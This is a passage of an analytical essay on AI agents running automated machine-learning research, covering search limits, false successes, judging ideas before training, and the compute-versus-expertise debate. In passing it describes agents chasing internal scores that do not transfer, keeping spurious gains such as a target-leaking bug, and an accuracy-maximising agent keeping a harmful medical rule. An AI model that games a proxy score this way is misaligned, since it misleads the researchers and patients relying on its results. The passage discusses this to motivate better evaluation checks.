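The agent did some diagnostic work. After a success, it usually ran an ablation to see which part of the change had mattered. It also found that splitting the attention into several heads, which usually helps in transformers, made this network worse, and it explained this by how channel attention divides up the image. But its tools were for code, training curves, papers and notes. It had no special tools for intervening on a trained network, so it learned about each idea mainly by training a network that used it. Near the end, it repeatedly wrote that it should try a fundamentally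 different kind of operation, then proposed another small variation. The researchers' instructions had suggested testing how much results varied between seeds, but the agent never did.

Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of this on the rule for keeping changes, which makes the search move in small steps from the current best design. That seems right, and it means a better workflow could improve the results without a better model. But they studied only one agent on one problem and did not test an alternative rule.

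The agent also carried settings to larger models without rechecking them. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, lowered accuracy in the small network but raised it by 0.77 points in a larger one with more classes. The effects of two other settings also reversed. The agent retuned its training settings only after a person told it to. On ImageNet, its two accepted ideas raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%, a gain so small that only repeated runs could confirm it.

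Finding a real weakness doesn't guarantee a good revision either. In the later rounds of *A-Evolve-Training*, the agents noticed that the model was weak in one area of reasoning and trained it to do better there. Their internal score reached a record, but the gain did not carry over to the competition's test. In each round, one of the eight agents retrained the baseline to measure noise. This control is useful, but it can't detect an internal test that rewards the wrong thing.

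Agents may do better if they judge ideas before training anything. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) found in public records of automated research that 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds, but only 43% from the sixth round onwards. The average number of runs needed to find a helpful change therefore rises from 1.4 to 2.3. In the paper's tests, a language model shown two proposed changes, only one of which had helped, picked the right one 79.5% of the time. This figure counts only the pairs on which the model's repeated judgements agreed, and a real list of ideas doesn't come in pairs with exactly one winner. The result is still promising, because reading two proposals uses almost no compute compared with training two models.

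### Expertise, compute and judgement

The argument that agents remove the need for expertise is strongest for knowledge of the mechanism. The developer with the faulty softmax could now ask a language model, which would very probably recognise the error. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes the traditional loop as limited by human working hours, a limit that agents don't share. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved all three starting recipes, and no person chose their experiments after launch. The agents in *A-Evolve-Training* ranked eighth out of about 4,000 entries, a result few human specialists could expect to match.

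Evidence from the large laboratories is mixed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The laboratory had been more cautious in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure covers all kinds of code, and a person who steers a change may contribute anything from one sentence to the whole idea, so it shows that people are still involved in most of the work but not how much expertise they need.

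The opposing view is that agents move the bottleneck to compute and judgement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. The agents' experiments also support this view. A search with 100 ten-minute runs takes about 17 GPU-hours. The same search would take about 30,000 GPU-hours with Hugging Face's small tests, and about 200,000 with its longer tests at SmolLM3's full size, which is most of the compute used in the main training run. At that scale, an agent, like a person, has to rule out most of its ideas without training models to test them.

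More experiments also produce more false successes. If an agent tests 100 changes that have no effect, once each, the best result will on average beat the true baseline by about 2.5 times the seed noise. An agent that keeps any change that raises the score will keep that one, and would also have kept Sengupta's bug, which let a model use the token it was supposed to predict. Someone has to build evaluations that catch such cases. Chen and colleagues included correctness checks for this reason. *Athanor* (2026), which has agents diagnose a model's weaknesses before they plan its further training, hides the final evaluation from them.

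Judgement, rather than compute, limits work on small tables of medical data. An agent told to maximise accuracy on the pneumonia data would keep the rule that asthma lowers predicted risk. The language model inside it very probably contains the information that asthma is dangerous, but using that information would not raise the agent's score. A doctor can supply the missing instruction in a sentence, such as "predicted risk must never fall because a patient has asthma", but someone has to think to ask before the agent starts.
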